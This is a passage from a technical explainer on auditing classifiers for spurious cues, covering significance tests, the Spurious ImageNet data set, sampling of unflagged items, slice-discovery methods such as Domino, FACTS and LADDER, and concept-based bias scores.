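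z = (r₁ − r₀) ÷ √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)]

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples in the two groups, and r is the rate in both groups combined. The test is one-sided, so only a higher rate in the group with the pattern counts as evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava set the significance threshold at 0.01, which corresponds to a z of about 2.33.

For example, suppose the model wrongly labels as contradictions 60 of the 300 non-contradiction pairs that contain a negation (20%) and 270 of the 2,700 that don't (10%). Then r is 0.11 and z is about 5.3, so the pattern easily passes the test. With a tenth as many examples and the same rates, z would be about 1.7 and the pattern would fail, so a failure may only mean that there were too few examples. With enough examples, even a tiny difference will pass, so the auditor should report the two rates along with the result.

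The test covers only false positives of the associated label. For false negatives, an auditor can compare the miss rate on true contradictions without negation to the miss rate on those with it.

The test also combines different true labels, which can mislead just as pooling waterbirds and landbirds did earlier. In MNLI, neutral pairs (those with no logical relation) might contain more negations and also be easier to mistake for contradictions than pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. Running the test separately for each true label avoids this but leaves fewer examples in each group. For example, one of MNLI's development sets has only 87 neutral pairs with a negation. BERT's accuracy is lowest on this group, at about 62%.

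Ravuru and Srivastava ran the screen on the training data, where a model may have memorised the answers to some conflicting examples and so make fewer of the errors that the test counts. An audit set avoids this problem. But a pattern that passes the screen may still only accompany the real cause of the errors, so they then edited the sentences.

### Finding non-members that have the cue

Moayeri and colleagues compared pictures within the same class, so their gaps concern false negatives. To study false positives, an auditor needs pictures that show the cue without the object, such as a hummingbird feeder with no hummingbird. An audit set may contain very few of these.

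In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for error examples in OpenImages, a separate collection of about 9 million photographs. They first took a network trained on ImageNet and identified the main components of variation in its internal activations across each class's training pictures. Each component adds to or subtracts from the class score. One person viewed the ten most promising components for each class, and a second checked those the first had marked spurious. This left 322 spurious components in 233 classes. One component for "hummingbird" responds to feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures.

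They chose 100 classes, with one spurious component each, and built a data set called Spurious ImageNet:

- They kept the OpenImages photographs that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the class.
- They sorted these by how much the spurious component contributed to the class score.
- Two people went through the top of the list and accepted a picture only if both agreed that it showed the cue and not the object.
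- They stopped at 75 pictures per class.

The resulting pictures include graffiti that classifiers label "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves that they label "koala". Because people confirmed that the object is absent, these pictures are much better evidence than false positives taken straight from a list of errors.

Neuhaus and colleagues use the pictures to score other classifiers. For "hummingbird", the score is the probability that a classifier assigns a higher hummingbird probability to a random test picture of a hummingbird than to a random feeder picture. A classifier that ignored the cue should score close to 1. The network they used to find the components averaged 0.63 over the 100 classes. ConvNeXt-L, a stronger network, averaged 0.80, or 0.91 if it had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. That version has separate classes for some of the cues, such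 as bird feeders and flags.

These scores do not measure how often a classifier mistakes a feeder for a hummingbird, because at least two classifiers had already misclassified every picture in the collection. Suppose there are 10,000 feeder pictures without a bird, and at least two of the four classifiers misclassify 300 of them. A new classifier that misclassifies half of those 300 and 1% of the rest has an error rate of 50% on the selected pictures but about 2.5% on all 10,000. The selected pictures are useful for proving that the failure exists and for seeing what it looks like. To estimate how common it is, the auditor has to choose pictures by cue and true class alone, before running the classifier.

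*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) similarly selects on failure, starting from errors that models made on existing visual question-answering tests. GPT-4o judged whether a spurious cue could explain each error and named the cue, and people checked its answers. The project then tested several models on images with and without each cue, and kept the cases in which accuracy differed by at least 30 percentage points for at least one model. With several models and a limited number of images, some differences will reach 30 points partly by luck, so an auditor who selects cues this way should measure the differences again on new images.

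### Why the auditor must read unflagged items

If an audit set already has true labels, the auditor can list false negatives as easily as false positives. If people add the labels after the classifier has run, they may check only the items it flagged as belonging to the class. They will then find false positives but no false negatives, which are all among the unflagged items.

Farahat describes an audit in which Battaglia and colleagues checked how reliably a classifier identified remote jobs. They drew 1,000 job postings at random, read the 26 that the classifier had flagged as remote, and found that 9 were not. They did not read the other 974, so they could not measure how many remote jobs the classifier missed. If 1% of those 974 were remote, the classifier would have missed about 10 remote jobs and found 17, a miss rate of 37%. If 3% were remote, the miss rate would have been about 63%.

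Farahat's data suggest that this matters. A small language model read 35,618 LinkedIn postings and judged whether each job was remote. When its answers were checked against the employer's entry in a field of the posting, it had wrongly flagged about 1% of the jobs that were not remote and missed 55% of those that were. About half of the missed postings had no mention of working arrangements in their text, so not all of the misses were reading errors.

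The model tended to catch short postings that announced remote work near the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once in the middle or at the end. An auditor who suspected that the model relied on a prominent early mention would need the missed postings to check. The flagged postings alone would make the classifier look very accurate, because about 95% of them were remote according to their text.

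Finding misses can take a lot of reading when the class is rare, since most unflagged items are correct. Farahat recommends sampling flagged and unflagged items separately, and reading more of the unflagged items in the groups where misses are likely. Each sampled item then counts in proportion to the number of items it represents. A large enough sample is informative even if it contains no misses, because if n random items contain none, the true share of misses is probably below roughly 3 ÷ n. About 28,500 of the LinkedIn postings were unflagged and contained no keyword for remote work. Farahat's audit covered 336 of them and found no remote jobs, so the share of remote jobs among them is probably below about 0.9%.

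### When the cue lowers accuracy

A spurious cue can also make a classifier less likely to recognise members of the class. In 15.7% of the classes that Moayeri and colleagues studied, models were less accurate when the spurious cue was present. For "car wheel", where the cue is the metal body of a car, average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the pictures that showed the cue most strongly.

This happens because a cue can be more strongly associated with another class. Car bodies often appear with car wheels, but they are an intrinsic feature of ImageNet's several car classes. A lot of bodywork in an image therefore raises the scores for those classes more than the score for "car wheel". Of the spurious features that Moayeri and colleagues found, 63.8% were intrinsic to some other class.

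The stronger class can also have a spurious link to the cue. Neuhaus and colleagues give the example of water jets, which appear with both fountains and fireboats but more often with fireboats in the training pictures. Classifiers then label many fountains with jets as fireboats. An auditor who looked only at fountains would find the cue in the false negatives, where they expected it to be missing, and might conclude that the classifier does not rely on it. But the same pictures are false positives for "fireboat" that contain the cue, as expected if the classifier relies on it.

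With more than two classes, the auditor should use a two-sided test, which detects a difference in either direction, and record which class the classifier predicted for each error. If the classifier predicted one other class for most errors with the cue, the auditor can repeat the comparison with that class as the one suspected of being linked to the cue.

Some of these errors result more from the labels than from the classifier. In the classes with the largest reversals, Moayeri and colleagues found pictures with several objects, in which the labelled object was often less prominent than another. For example, a photograph of a whole car may be labelled "car wheel", and a classifier that predicts a type of car is marked wrong even though it has described the picture correctly.

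## How can errors reveal a cue that nobody suspected?

An auditor who doesn't suspect the water cannot sort the pictures by it, so they have to work out what the errors have in common. An error slice is a coherent group of examples on which a classifier does unusually badly, such as waterbirds in bamboo forests. The search for these groups is called slice discovery. Most of the methods below need only the classifier's predictions or activations on labelled examples, though some train a new network. Ranking a network's internal concepts by gradients is a separate approach.

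### Early methods

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called Barlow. It describes each image by the activations of a second network, which is trained to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs because people find the units of such a network easier to interpret. For each class, Barlow separately analyses the images that truly belong to it and the images the classifier assigned to it, which keeps false negatives apart from false positives. It picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier was wrong, then fits a decision tree, at most three levels deep, that predicts the errors from those features.

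Each path through the tree is a simple rule. For example, an ordinary ImageNet classifier got 30.9% of purses wrong, but 41.8% of those on which one feature was weak. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the other purses. Heatmaps suggested that the feature responds to buckles. A buckle is arguably part of a purse, so the classifier may be relying too heavily on an intrinsic feature. Barlow cannot distinguish this from a spurious cue, and its developers leave that judgment to a person.

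*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses errors to train a new classifier but does not identify the cue behind them. It trains a network for a limited number of steps, collects the training examples that the network gets wrong, and trains a second network on data that repeats those examples many times. The errors stand in for the disadvantaged group, so nobody has to label the backgrounds of the training pictures. Developers still need group labels for a validation set, because they tune the method by its worst-group error.

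*Domino* (2022) looks for the groups themselves. It represents each image with CLIP, a widely used image-text model, and fits a mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points and estimates the position, spread and size of each. In Domino, each cloud also has its own typical true label and prediction. One cloud might therefore contain birds among trees that are waterbirds but that the classifier calls landbirds. The fit maximises this sum over all images:

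log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(embedding | slice j) × [P(true label | slice j) × P(prediction | slice j)]^γ

A larger γ makes the images in a slice more alike in their labels and predictions, and a smaller one makes them more alike in appearance. Domino then finds the phrase that best matches each slice.

In Domino's own tests, the much simpler method of splitting the data by true label and prediction worked very well when a strong correlation caused the errors, and sometimes beat the mixture model. This fits the earlier worked example, where 95% of the false negatives lacked the cue, so the list of false negatives was already an almost pure slice. The mixture model had a clear advantage when the failing group was merely rare.

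### Strengthening the bias before clustering

A plain list of errors is less useful when a class has several kinds of conflicting example, or when the network has memorised the conflicting examples and gets them right. *FACTS* ("First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice"), by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, addresses both problems by training a network that is more biased than usual, then using it to help cluster the images.

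To strengthen the bias, they use heavy weight decay, a penalty on the size of the network's weights:

minimise: average classification loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

With a large λ, the network cannot easily memorise exceptions and tends to learn the simplest rule that fits most examples. If the background is easier to learn than the bird, that rule will use the background. They also sample the classes equally often, since a heavily restricted network might otherwise always predict the larger class.

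They have no cue labels for measuring which λ strengthens the bias most, so they use the network's confidence. For each λ, they take the network at its peak training accuracy and record the probability it gives to each image's true label. They compute the variance of these probabilities within each class, average the variances across classes, and choose the λ with the highest average.

Suppose 95% of waterbirds are on water, and a network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on water and 0.1 on land. The variance of that probability across waterbirds is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.8², or about 0.03. If the network had memorised the waterbirds on land and gave nearly every waterbird a probability of 0.99, the variance would be close to zero. A high variance therefore suggests that the class has split into confident successes and confident failures.

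Their hardest test used NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different settings. They chose six classes and six settings and paired them up, so that 95% of the training images with a given setting belonged to one class. Each class had five kinds of conflicting example, one for each of the other settings. The variance peaked at a λ of 1.0, 10,000 times the weight decay they used for ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA. On the training images, an ordinary network was 0.1 percentage points more accurate on aligned examples than on conflicting ones, compared with 23 points for the amplified network.

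This gap makes the conflicting examples easier to find. One can rank the images in a class by the probability of their true label, lowest first, and see how close to the top the conflicting ones come. Average precision, which measures this on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.14 with the ordinary network to 0.31 with the amplified one, though many aligned examples still ranked above conflicting ones.

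The second step separates the kinds of conflicting example. It fits one mixture model per class, with 36 slices, to each validation image's CLIP embedding and the amplified network's logits (its raw scores for each class). The images in a slice therefore look alike and get similar scores from the amplified network. For birds, which the experiment had paired with grass, the slices with the lowest accuracy showed birds on water (21%), at sunset (22%) and in trees (33%), while a slice of birds on grass had 100% accuracy.

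The usual measure of success is Precision@10. For each known conflicting group, researchers find the slice whose ten most typical images include the most members of that group, then average the proportion of members in those ten images over all the groups. On the hardest version of NICO++, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino 0.27. The two methods tied on Waterbirds (1.0) and CelebA (0.9), where each class has at most one conflicting group. Most of the gain on NICO++ seems to come from the biased network's logits, since the score fell to 0.38 without them and only to 0.58 without CLIP.

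Precision@10 uses the correct answer to pick the best slice, which a real auditor cannot do. Sorting the slices by accuracy is a reasonable substitute, and in this test it put most of the conflicting slices near the top. A more serious problem is that FACTS needs training data, and its first step uses an amplified network that nobody plans to use in practice. That network shows which shortcuts the data offer, but the audited classifier might hardly use them, so the auditor should check that the classifier also does badly on the slices.

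### Putting the errors into words

Someone still has to work out what the images in a slice share, and people may read them wrongly. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, developed Bias-to-Text, which turns errors into keywords. Their example with missed waterbirds went as follows:

1. The classifier recognised 86.7% of the waterbirds in the validation set, and they collected the ones it missed.
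2. A captioning model wrote a description of each missed bird.
3. A keyword extractor picked out common words and phrases, including "bird", "forest" and "bamboo forest".
4. CLIP measured how well each phrase fitted the missed waterbirds and the recognised ones.

The score for a phrase is a simple difference:

score = average similarity to misclassified images − average similarity to correctly classified images

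"Bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored −0.09. The captions often mention birds, but captions of the waterbirds that the classifier got right would too, and the subtraction removes words common to both sets.

Kim and colleagues point out that these keywords name the opposite of the biased concept. For example, the missed waterbirds were in forests, and the auditor has to infer the cue from that. Words with strongly negative scores can give a more direct hint. For blond people in CelebA, "man" scored 1.06 and "actress" scored −1.63.

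To check the score, they ranked waterbird images by their similarity to each keyword and measured how well the ranking separated correct predictions from errors. This measure had a correlation of −0.95 with the score. That is weaker support than it seems, because both compare the CLIP similarities of the same correct and incorrect images, so we would expect them to correlate.

The captioning model can also make the same mistake as the classifier. Among landbirds that the classifier missed, the top keyword was "seagull", with a score of 3.10, ahead of "beach" and "water". Gulls are waterbirds, so there should be none in this class. The captioning model probably saw landbirds by the sea and called them gulls. The wrong keyword still suggests a sea background, but an auditor who took it literally would conclude that the classifier fails on gulls.

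*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) looks for what the misclassified images lack. It translates the classifier's internal activations into the space of an image-text model and, within one class, subtracts the average for the errors from the average for the correct predictions. It then searches a collection of captions or medical reports for the sentences closest to this difference. A language model, given these sentences but no images, proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes five test sentences for each. LADDER uses the test sentences to find images that seem to lack the attribute, and flags those images as an error slice if their error rate is at least 10% above that of the class.

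One of LADDER's tests concerned pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so many X-rays of pneumothorax show a tube, but this doesn't help a classifier find untreated patients. The retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and the language model proposed the tubes as a bias. Among patients with pneumothorax, the classifier was right about 98% of the time when LADDER labeled a tube as present and 31% when it labeled a tube as absent.

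That contrast may be exaggerated. LADDER judges whether a tube is present from the classifier's own activations, so an X-ray that the classifier fails to recognise might seem to lack a tube partly for that reason. Ghosh and colleagues also report about 60% accuracy for an ordinarily trained classifier on pneumothorax patients without tubes, identified using separate annotations. The two figures may not cover exactly the same images, but we would expect a gap in this direction if LADDER's judgments about tubes depend on the classifier's errors.

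LADDER can also search records that accompany the images, which can include details that a caption would be unlikely to mention, such as the patient's age or how the image file encodes brightness. For a breast cancer classifier, it found a 19.5% accuracy gap between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and a 10% gap between two brightness encodings.

Neither approach to wording is consistently better. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bias-to-Text had a higher Precision@10 than LADDER on Waterbirds (0.92 versus 0.86), while LADDER scored higher on CelebA (0.85 versus 0.64).

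### Methods from 2026

A separate model generates the captions, so they may describe the images well without explaining the classifier's mistakes. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "lake background" or "medium size", and then predict the class from those concepts alone.

CB-SLICE starts with the model's errors on a validation set. For each concept, it calculates how much the class probabilities would be expected to change if someone fixed that concept as absent or present:

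expected change = (1 − p) × D(absent) + p × D(present)

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new class probabilities are from the old ones. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the largest expected changes and clusters the errors by their scores on those concepts. For each cluster, it returns the concepts that most affect which images belong to the cluster.

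On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE had a Precision@10 of 0.83 and Domino 0.62 with a model that learned concepts and classes together. With a model that learned the concepts first, the scores were 0.78 and 0.72. Domino had scored a perfect 1.0 on Waterbirds in the FACTS experiments. Its lower scores here may come largely from the audit set, because Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training data, where examples that conflict with the spurious correlation are rare. The official validation set does not have that correlation.

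The concepts also help explain some errors in more detail. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so water alone did not explain its failures. In one slice, it had wrongly predicted that the landbirds were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, as are all the medium-sized birds with a lake behind them. The errors therefore seem to come from the combination of a lake and a misjudged size.

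But CB-SLICE can name only concepts on its list. For Waterbirds, the list had 112 annotated bird attributes and the background, so someone had already thought to record the background. For a dataset of cats and dogs, the list was generated automatically, which reduces this problem but may leave gaps. The method also needs a concept bottleneck model, so an auditor with an ordinary frozen classifier would have to build one on top of it.

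*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) adapts Domino to chest X-rays. The auditor cannot see inside the classifier, but has the images, radiology reports and metadata such as the camera position. A medical image-text model converts all three into vectors, and Domino's mixture model groups the vectors into slices. The framework describes each slice using words that are more distinctive of its reports than of reports for correctly classified images of the same class.

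They tested it on pneumothorax classifiers they had deliberately biased. In the training data, support devices such as tubes had a correlation of 0.7 with the absence of pneumothorax, the reverse of the link in LADDER's example. A classifier that relied on the devices would therefore miss pneumothorax in patients with devices. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each with 1,000 training images and 300 test images, and required an accuracy gap of at least 10% between images with and without devices. The distinctive words were consistently about devices, such as "tube" and "line".

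The clustering results are harder to interpret because each run could produce up to five slices and only the best one was reported. Average Precision@10 was 0.567 with images alone and 0.638 with images and metadata. Without clustering, 47.2% of the errors had the attribute, so the best of five random groups of ten errors would score about 0.65 on average. The comparison is rough because the slices can also contain correct predictions, but these scores give little reason to think that clustering improved on the plain list of errors. The framework had a much clearer advantage when the failing group was rare in training, scoring 0.742 with all three sources of information, against 0.301 without clustering.

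*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) looks for cues using only the probabilities that a classifier returns, without errors or an audit set. An image generator draws a prompt such as "a picture of a bird", and the method records the classifier's probability for the target class. Language models then revise the prompt to raise that probability, for up to 1,000 rounds. Another model describes the high-scoring images, and UNBOX counts the words in the descriptions. On Waterbirds, these counts identified "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

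To test the words, Carnemolla and colleagues used them to sort the training images into groups and retrained a classifier with group DRO. It reached 88.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 90.7% using the words from Bias-to-Text and 89.9% using the true background labels. This confirms that the words separate the backgrounds, but it does not prove that the original classifier used the backgrounds. An image generator that draws a duck will often add a pond, so "water" would be common in the descriptions whether or not the classifier relied on it.

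UNBOX also has trouble with cues that are hard to name. It failed on howler monkeys, where the classifier seems to use subtle textures in the foliage. A full search takes around four hours per class, at about 15 seconds per round on two high-end processors. It is most useful to an auditor who has no labelled examples, or whose examples don't include the combination that would reveal the cue.

| Method | Takes in | Computes | Returns |
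|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Labels, predictions, features from a second network | A small decision tree for each class | Rules about features, with images to interpret |
| *Just Train Twice* | Training data, validation groups | The errors of a first network | A new classifier |
| *Domino* | Labels, predictions, image embeddings | One mixture model for all classes | Slices with phrases |
| FACTS | Training data, labelled validation images | A more biased network, then a mixture model per class | Slices |
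| Bias-to-Text | Correct and incorrect images of a class | Caption keywords and their similarity scores | Keywords typical of errors |
| LADDER | Labels, internal activations, a collection of text | Average difference, matching sentences, hypotheses | Attributes that errors lack |
| CB-SLICE | A concept bottleneck model and its errors | Clusters of concept scores | Slices with concepts |
| Multimodal framework | Labels, predictions, X-rays, reports, metadata | A mixture model and word frequencies | Slices with words |
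| UNBOX | Output probabilities | A search over prompts | Words associated with a class |

### Why a group of errors is only a hypothesis

Errors can form a coherent group even if no spurious cue caused them. Bias-to-Text found the keyword "bee" among images labelled "fly", but the images showed bees and the labels were wrong. LADDER found that a classifier recognised 97.3% of flying waterbirds and 68.6% of the others. Flying is not the cue the makers of Waterbirds planted. Flight could make a bird's shape easier to see, or LADDER could be confusing flight with an open sky over the sea. We can't tell which from the slice alone.

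Mixing false negatives with false positives can hide a cue completely. In the earlier worked example, 105 of the 210 errors have a water background and 105 have a land background, because the missed waterbirds on land balance the landbirds on water mistaken for waterbirds. The 790 correct predictions are also split evenly between the two backgrounds. Comparing all errors with all correct predictions would therefore show no difference in background, even though the classifier relies on it heavily.

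Clustering the mixed errors by appearance would probably recover a forest group and a lake group, but the auditor could easily misread them. The classifier gets 245 of the 250 landbirds in forests right, and nearly all its errors there are missed waterbirds. An auditor who looked only at the forest group could conclude that the classifier does badly in forests generally.

Liu and colleagues had a related problem when they trained classifiers on wrong labels. Errors on negative examples outnumbered those in the group they wanted to find, and the clusters around the few positive examples were unstable. In a single trial, they clustered only the misclassified images, one class at a time. Precision more than doubled for every type of input except metadata alone. One trial is weak evidence, but the change takes little effort and keeps false positives separate from false negatives.

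Zhang and colleagues test possible causes of failure as part of the search for them. Their method, designed mainly for programs that locate objects in images, describes each possible cause in words and scores how well each object fits the description. It keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as the fit improves. In their examples, "dumpsters that look like trucks" passed. "Very distant cars" failed because the error rate followed no consistent trend, and "cars hidden by trees" had too few examples to judge. The test filters out many groups that arise by chance, but a description of something that merely occurs alongside the real cause can also pass.

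An auditor who tries dozens of phrases on the same errors will find some that fit by chance. A simple precaution is to search for candidate cues in one half of the audit set and test them in the other.

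## How do false negatives and false positives single out concepts inside a network?

A concept direction is a vector in a network's internal activations that corresponds to a recognisable property, such as waves or foliage. An auditor can remove a concept direction from the network to see whether the network's answers change, which they can't do with the groups of pictures, sometimes with descriptions, that slice discovery produces. In May 2026, Vitry and colleagues published a method that extracts these directions from a frozen network and uses the network's errors to pick out the ones that are probably spurious.

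For each class, the method works as follows:

1. Collect the audit pictures that the network assigns to the class, and cut patches from them.
2. Break the patches' activations down into a small set of concept directions.
3. For every false negative and false positive of the class, record which concepts are active.
4. Change the activations by one step that makes the correct label more probable, and record the active concepts again.
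5. Score each concept by how often the step adds it to false negatives and removes it from false positives.

### Breaking activations down into concepts

The first two steps come from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which splits a network into two parts. The first part turns a picture into a list of activations, and the second turns those activations into class scores. Vitry and colleagues split the network at the last layer that sets negative values to zero, so no activation is negative.

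The patches come from every picture that the network assigns to the class, correctly or not. Fel and colleagues want to understand the network rather than the labels, and they warn that using only correct predictions could hide important failures. In one of their examples, a false positive, a ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the Moon a "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow.

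Patches make water and birds easier to separate because a small piece of a picture may show only water or only part of a bird. For convolutional networks such as ResNets, CRAFT averages each unit's activation over all positions in a patch, so grass counts as the same concept whether it is at the top or the bottom.

The activations form a table A, with one row per patch and one column per unit. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

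minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with every entry of U and W zero or more

Each of the r columns of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a patch contains. The auditor chooses r. The fitting procedure alternates between improving U with W fixed and improving W with U fixed.

Suppose a network has three units and the factorisation finds two concepts, "water" = (2, 0, 1) and "waterbird body" = (0, 3, 1). A patch of lake with activations (4, 0, 2) contains two parts water and no waterbird body. A patch with activations (2, 3, 2), perhaps a duck's flank against a pond, contains one part of each. For a whole picture, the method keeps the concept vectors in W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each that best reproduce the picture's activations.

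Since the amount of a concept can't be negative, concepts can only be added together. This makes them easier for people to interpret, because a lake can't be represented as "forest minus trees". Fel and colleagues add that the constraint pushes many of the amounts to exactly zero, so it makes sense to call a concept active or inactive in a picture.

The factorisation is fitted to reproduce the activations, and it can do this well while losing something small that matters to the prediction. *FACE* (2025) adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions from the original and reconstructed activations. Vitry and colleagues use the factorisation without this penalty.

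Fel and colleagues also rank concepts, by how much of the variation in the network's output each one accounts for. This ranking shows which concepts matter to the network, but a high rank doesn't show that a concept is spurious, because legitimate concepts such as a waterbird's body should matter too. Vitry and colleagues use the network's errors to distinguish spurious concepts from legitimate ones.

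### One corrective step on each error

In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss shows how to change a network's weights so that the correct label becomes more probable. Here the weights stay as they are, and the gradient changes the activations of a single picture:

a′ = a − d × ∇ₐL

In this formula, a is the list of activations, L is the loss for the true label (the negative logarithm of its probability), and d is the step size. The method sets any negative entries of a′ to zero, then recalculates the amount of each concept.

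Let Iₖ(a) be 1 if concept k is active in a picture with activations a, and 0 if it is not. For a class y:

E_FN(k) = average over FN(y) of [Iₖ(a′) − Iₖ(a)]

E_FP(k) = average over FP(y) of [Iₖ(a) − Iₖ(a′)]

S(k) = ½ × [E_FN(k) + E_FP(k)]

E_FN is high if the step usually adds the concept to false negatives, and E_FP is high if it usually removes the concept from false positives. The bias score S is their average and lies between −1 and 1. Each error requires one backward pass through the end of the network and solving two small fitting problems.

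Here is the calculation for the class "waterbird" on eight invented errors. Each cell shows whether the concept is active before and after the step.

| Error | Water | Waterbird body |
|---|---|---|
| **False negatives** | | |
| Gull in bamboo | no → yes | yes → yes |
| Duck in a forest | no → yes | yes → yes |
| Heron half hidden by trees | no → yes | no → yes |
| Pelican on a lake, seen from behind | yes → yes | yes → yes |
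| **False positives** | | |
| Warbler by a lake | yes → no | no → no |
| Sparrow by a lake | yes → no | no → no |
| Raven on a beach | yes → no | yes → no |
| Thrush in a forest | no → no | no → no |

The step adds water to three of the four false negatives and removes it from three of the four false positives, so water scores ½ × (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75. It adds the body to one false negative, the heron, and removes it from one false positive, the raven, so the body scores 0.25. Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as spurious if it scores above 0.55.

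### Why the score separates the two concepts

Both concepts support "waterbird", and the step adds each one to every missed waterbird that lacks it. The scores differ because most of the missed waterbirds already had the body. This assumes that false negatives have the intrinsic features of their class and false positives lack them, which is only roughly true of real pictures.

With two classes, the gradient contributes less than one might expect. After the layer that Vitry and colleagues chose, a ResNet only averages over positions and multiplies by a fixed set of weights. Let v be the weights for "waterbird" minus the weights for "landbird". Then the step works out as:

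missed waterbird: a′ = a + d × P(landbird) × v

landbird mistaken for a waterbird: a′ = a − d × P(waterbird) × v

Every correction therefore moves the activations along the same line, forwards for false negatives and backwards for false positives, and only the length of the step depends on the picture. Vitry and colleagues set d to 20,000, and the network gives the wrong label a probability above one half on every error, so the step is more than 10,000 times v. Unless the weights are tiny, this step far outweighs the picture's original activations. All the false negatives therefore end up with nearly the same active concepts, those that support "waterbird", and all the false positives with those that support "landbird".

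So the "after" entries are practically constant, and the score depends on the "before" entries. For a concept that the step always adds to false negatives and always removes from false positives:

S = ½ × (share of false negatives without the concept + share of false positives with it)

A concept that supports "landbird" moves the other way and can't score above zero, so the gradient picks out the concepts that support the class. The method then counts informative errors, much as an auditor would by hand, but uses a direction in the network instead of a label for the cue. This probably also explains why the score in the Colored MNIST experiments became more reliable as d grew and then levelled off. Once the step is much larger than the starting activations, lengthening it further hardly changes which concepts are active.

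With ten classes, the corrections no longer all lie on one line. A 4 that the network labels "1" needs a different correction from a 4 that it labels "7", so the gradient matters more.

A class-supporting concept scores 0.5 when it is active in equal percentages of the false negatives and false positives. If it is active in 60% of each, for example, it scores ½ × (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5. A score above 0.5 means only that the concept is more common among false positives than among false negatives.

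A concept can score high even in a classifier with no bias. With two classes, the network by definition finds more evidence for "waterbird" in every false positive than in any false negative, so at least some of the class-supporting evidence must be stronger in the false positives. A classifier that uses only the bird will mistake ravens that look like cormorants for waterbirds and miss herons that are barely visible, and the body concept could then score well above 0.5. A high score is good evidence that a concept drives the network's mistakes, but a person still has to look at the patches to judge whether the concept is spurious.

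### Do high-scoring concepts match the known cue?

Waterbirds has masks that mark which pixels belong to the bird, so Vitry and colleagues could measure the share of background in the patches that activate each concept most. Concepts that scored above 0.55 averaged more than 80% background. They also plotted one sea concept and one bird concept before and after the step. The step consistently added the sea concept to missed waterbirds and removed it from false positives, while the bird concept changed much less.

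Much of any bird photograph is background, so the 80% figure is less convincing than the content of the patches. An automatic labelling program described the main flagged concept for landbirds with words such as "bamboo", and the main one for waterbirds with "wave" and "sea". Two rarer concepts mixed background with bird. The patches for autumn leaves included a bird's wing with leaf-like camouflage, and those for a coastline often showed the edge between a bird and the sea.

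The next step was to check whether the flagged concepts are active in the test pictures that have the cue. This was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 for two yes-or-no properties, with 0 for no association. On Waterbirds, the average absolute value over the statistically significant pairs was 0.39 for flagged concepts and 0.15 for the others. An average network had about four flagged concepts, so each one probably captures only part of the background.

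The match with gender on CelebA was much weaker, at 0.16 for flagged concepts and 0.12 for the rest, and no concept reached 0.4. The difference was statistically significant but too small to let an auditor guess that gender was the cue. The flagged concepts included lips, eye make-up, hairlines and dark backgrounds. The dark backgrounds correlated with men at 0.32.

One concept that the method often flagged for the class "blond" shows blond hair, which is the intrinsic feature. Vitry and colleagues noticed that the hair in the patches is long, and suggest that the direction may capture length more than colour. If so, the concept would be missing from most blond men and present in many women with darker hair, and its high score would be justified. But a network that fails to detect blond hair in some portraits could produce the same score. Because the hair in the patches is both long and blond,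 looking at them doesn't show which property the direction captures.

Vitry and colleagues trained some networks on a version of Colored MNIST in which the digits' colours had no link to the class, so there was no colour cue to find. The method still flagged between one and two concepts per network on average, though none scored above 0.7. One would expect this if class-supporting concepts tend to score around 0.5 or a little higher even without a bias. The threshold of 0.55 leaves little margin, and Vitry and colleagues chose it by comparing scores with the known cues, which an auditor who doesn't know the cue can't do. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more cues.

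### Suppressing the flagged concepts

If a flagged concept really carries the cue, removing it should help most where the cue misleads the network. Vitry and colleagues merged the concepts of all classes into one set, combining any that were nearly identical. For each test picture, they subtracted the flagged concepts from the activations:

suppressed a = a − Σ over flagged k of (amount of concept k × direction of concept k)

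They rescaled the result to its original length and let the rest of the network classify it. For comparison, they also suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

| | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 82.1 | 45.9 | 95.3 | 43.4 |
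| Flagged concepts suppressed | 86.4 | 63.8 | 94.9 | 53.8 |
| Random concepts suppressed | 84.8 | 43.7 | 94.1 | 45.4 |

The Waterbirds result is the strongest evidence for the method. Suppressing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 percentage points, while suppressing random concepts barely changed it. The random figure has a standard error of 8.5 points, so the 20-point difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance, though ten runs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

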